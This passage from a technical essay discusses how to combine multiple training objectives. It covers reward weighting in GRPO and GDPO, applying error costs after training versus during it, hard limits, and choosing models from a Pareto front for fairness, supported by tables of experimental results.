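Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, propose nearly the opposite correction. A reward only affects training when some answers in a group earn it and others don't. With four answers per group, this happens in 88% of groups for a reward that the model earns half the time, but in only 4% for one that it earns 99% of the time. Zheng and colleagues therefore increase the weight of rewards that rarely vary. In one experiment, adding a reward for brief reasoning lowered format compliance from 97.1% to 94.4% with GDPO, but only from 97.9% to 96.9% with their main method.

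For a reward that the model already earns 99% of the time, the first correction (at $\gamma = 1$) cuts the weight to a hundredth, and the second can multiply it by almost five. Which correction is better depends on what the reward is for. A developer might accept formatting errors in 1% of responses, but not dangerous medical advice. Both corrections adjust the weights using training statistics, which don't measure how much a failure matters.

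### Unequal costs of error

If a classifier outputs probabilities, developers can leave the weights out of training. Suppose a missed pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold rule used for the office light and the self-driving car then gives $1/(1+99) = 0.01$, so a doctor should follow up any patient with more than a 1% chance of pneumonia. For a patient with a 5% chance, counting a false alarm as 1, the expected harm is $0.05 \times 99 = 4.95$ from ignoring the X-ray and 0.95 from flagging it.

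With more than two possible diagnoses, a program can calculate the expected loss from each available decision and choose the decision with the lowest, since no single threshold applies. Whether there are two possible diagnoses or more, hospitals that weigh errors differently can use the same model.

The alternative is to put the 99-to-1 weights in the training loss. If a patient's chance of pneumonia is $q$, the best output under the weighted loss is

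$$\frac{99q}{99q + (1-q)}$$

which is 0.5 when $q$ is 0.01. A weighted network with a threshold of 0.5 should therefore flag the same patients as an ordinary network with a threshold of 0.01, provided that both have learned equally well.

The X-ray experiments by Autor and colleagues showed that they do not, since the ordinary networks did better even by the weighted loss once the researchers had converted their outputs with this formula. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers scaled the weights so that both kinds of network began with the same expected loss. They also repeated the test on the small photographs of CIFAR, with the extra weight on whichever class was hardest to recognise. These are the average weighted losses over five runs:

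| Class with 99 times the weight | Weights in training | Weights applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 |
| Infiltration (a hazy area in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 |

In every row except infiltration, the worst run with weights applied after training beat the best run with weights applied during training. For pneumonia, the advantage held at every stage of training, so it did not depend on when the researchers stopped.

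In their account, the weights give a network the right incentive for choosing an answer but a weaker one for learning to tell cases apart. Suppose half of a group of patients have a 50% chance of pneumonia and the other half have a 90% chance, but a network can't yet tell them apart and gives them all a 70% chance. Learning the difference would reduce its ordinary log loss on these patients by 17%, but its weighted loss by only 7%.

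Developers still cannot ignore how much each kind of error matters. Networks trained without the weights and left unadjusted did significantly worse on the weighted loss than networks trained with them. Applying the weights after training improved final decisions by about 6% for pneumonia and 2% for a collapsed lung, but did not improve them for the other two diseases.

The evidence covers two image tasks, with many classes and one extreme ratio of weights. Earlier work on two-class problems, which Autor and colleagues cite, found that accounting for the seriousness of different errors in the final decision mattered more than whether developers introduced this information during training or afterwards. Autor and colleagues also point out that heavy weights strengthen the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities, so weighted training might do better on some easy tasks. They compared each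 run's best result on the test images, which makes both methods look slightly better than they would in use.

Even so, this is the best experimental argument for training on accuracy and applying values later, because the weighted networks did worse by the standard they were trained to meet. Rodolfa and colleagues took a similar approach to fairness, leaving the trained models alone and changing how many people the program selected from each group. But applying values later works only when a model's output still leaves a decision to make. For example, a hospital can lower a threshold for pneumonia after training, but changing a threshold can't make a chatbot's rude answer polite.

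### Limits and strict priorities

A weighted sum lets a high score on one criterion make up for a serious failure on another. Suppose raters score a chatbot's answers out of 10 for helpfulness and safety, with equal weights. An answer that scores 10 for helpfulness and 2 for safety then beats one that scores 5 and 6. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, argue that developers should instead use hard limits or strict priorities where safety, privacy or the law is at stake. A minimum safety score of 5 would rule out the first answer, however helpful it is.

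Limits have problems of their own. Suppose a team has trained four models to find people who need help, and measures both accuracy and the gap between two groups in the share of needy people each model reaches:

| Model | Accuracy | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20 points |
| B | 89% | 8 points |
| C | 88% | 6 points |
| D | 80% | 5 points |

If the team allows a gap of at most 10 points and then maximises accuracy, it will choose B. If it allows at most 4 points, no model qualifies. Champion (2025), in *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning*, notes that setting good limits requires some knowledge of the Pareto front, which the team may not have before it trains the models.

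If the team gives accuracy strict priority over fairness, it chooses model A, and would do so even if A got only one more test case right than the others. Ignoring small differences in accuracy avoids this, but can make the team's preferences circular. Suppose the team prefers the fairer of two models when their accuracies are within 1.5 points of each other, and the more accurate one otherwise. It then prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C.

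The team can break the circle by measuring the 1.5 points from the most accurate model available. A and B then qualify, and the team picks B because it is fairer. But if A is withdrawn, B becomes the most accurate model, C qualifies, and the team switches to C. The choice between B and C therefore depends on whether A is available, even though the team would not choose A.

Reward designers often imitate a priority by making one reward conditional on another. Liu and colleagues did this after finding that ordinary weights were hard to control. Brevity is easier to learn than mathematics, and halving the weight on length barely changed how many answers were too long. They then gave the reward for length only to answers that were also correct. These are the results on AIME for a larger model, DeepSeek-R1-7B:

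| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length conditional on correctness | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length conditional on correctness | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the version with the conditional reward and GDPO was more accurate than the original model. The contest has 30 problems, so the 4.6-point gap between the two GDPO versions amounts to fewer than two problems. On the other four mathematics tests, the conditional version did better on two, tied on one and did slightly worse on one.

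Even this reward does not give correctness strict priority. A correct short answer earns 2, a correct long one earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. A model that gives only short answers and is right 60% of the time therefore averages 1.2, while a model that is always right but gives only long answers averages 1.

Other developers have reached similar conclusions about conditional rewards. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons and training notes, lists four attempts at versions of GDPO, none of which beat a single reward in which correctness controlled the rest. It concludes that lesser rewards should depend on correctness rather than count equally with it. The evidence is limited, since one run crashed or was unstable and another ran out of memory. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains AI agents for caregiving, likewise lists as a limitation that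 GDPO normalises safety in the same way as four other rewards.

### Choosing from a Pareto front

A team that cannot agree on weights or limits in advance can train a range of models and compare the results. In the table of four models above, no model beats another on both criteria, so all four are on the Pareto front. Moving from A to B lowers accuracy by 1 point and narrows the gap by 12 points, while moving from C to D lowers accuracy by 8 points and narrows the gap by 1.

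Engineers call B a knee, a point where the trade-off changes sharply. Champion cites an argument that decision-makers who haven't stated preferences will usually find knees the most interesting options, because moving away from one means losing a lot on some criterion. B is a sensible place to start a discussion, but that doesn't settle the choice, because the knee's location depends on the units, and a community that has been underserved for decades might still think C is worth giving up another point of accuracy.

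Champion compares methods that build priorities into the search, such as weights and limits, with methods that first map the whole Pareto front. Both reliably find Pareto-optimal models. In Suyun Liu and Luis Nunes Vicente's study of income prediction, a mapping method did better on parts of the front when the aim was to reduce disparities between men and women. When the aim was to reduce racial disparities, a method based on limits did better on parts of the front. Champion concludes that wanting the best trade-offs does not determine which kind of method to use, so people have to choose for other reasons.

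Some of those reasons are practical. Weights or limits take less computing when the team wants only one model. Mapping the front gives finer control, because evenly spaced weights often produce unevenly spaced models, and the mapped front is easier to update when new data arrive. The choice also affects who decides, and when. According to Champion, people who have clear requirements have good reason to state them before training, while others can learn from seeing the options. Stating requirements first also prevents anyone from adjusting them afterwards to suit a favourite model.

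Champion also suggests that the people a model judges may have a claim to a Pareto-optimal model, since otherwise they bear errors that serve no purpose. Some fairness methods do not ensure Pareto optimality. For example, judging models only by their error rate on the worst-off group gives the same score to a model that is wrong for 40% of each group and a model that is wrong for 40% of one group and 5% of the other.

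Learning preferences from people can also produce a choice of policies. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate reward model for each of several teachers instead of merging their judgements, then produces a set of policies that weight the teachers differently. Each person with a stake in the outcome can pick the policy that suits them best. This avoids blending the teachers' preferences before anyone has seen the consequences. However, the method still uses weighted sums to generate the policies, so it can miss compromises of the kind that Deep-Sea Treasure contains. People who share one robot also have to agree on one policy.

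### Does a final choice bring back the single ranking?

A sceptic can object that using several criteria doesn't avoid a single ranking, because the team with four models still has to use one of them. If it chooses B, it acts as if it had minimised a weighted sum in which closing the gap by one point was worth between a twelfth and a half of a point of accuracy. The team still makes a value judgement, but it does so when choosing a model rather than when setting the loss function.

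Someone still has to make the judgement, and a committee can make it as badly as an engineer can. But a committee deciding after training can compare an actual loss of 1 point of accuracy with an actual gain of 12 points of fairness, whereas an engineer who sets $\lambda$ before training has to guess its effect. The experiments with length rewards suggest that such guesses can be poor, since halving a weight had almost no effect.

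Reporting each criterion separately also shows which improvements involve no trade-off. On the AIME results for the larger model, GDPO beat GRPO on both accuracy and length, so there is no reason to prefer GRPO if only those two criteria matter. Choosing between ordinary GDPO and the conditional version does involve a trade-off, because one gives shorter answers and the other gives more correct ones. A single combined score would show both changes only as a rise or fall, which would hide this difference.

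Bao and colleagues argue that a combined score for a chatbot's helpfulness and safety doesn't show which of the two it gave up. They wrote 91 test prompts involving conflicting aims, disagreement between people or missing information, such as a request for security code from someone who might or might not have permission to use it. Only 13.7% of 364 responses from four models met the researchers' standard for recognising and handling the difficulty, although some of the failures looked suitably cautious or accurate. The prompts were artificial and the researchers present the test as a demonstration, so the percentage is weak evidence about ordinary use.

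Adding more criteria makes the Pareto front less helpful for choosing a model. If ten models have random, unrelated scores on two criteria, about three of them will be on the front on average. With five criteria, about eight will be. Comparing models without weights then eliminates few of them, and people have to choose among the rest almost entirely by judgement.

The benefit of a visible trade-off also depends on who can see it. If the team publishes only model B and its accuracy, the people it is used to judge cannot know that C would have reached the two groups more equally by giving up one more point of accuracy. They are then no better able to object than if an engineer had fixed $\lambda$ in the code.
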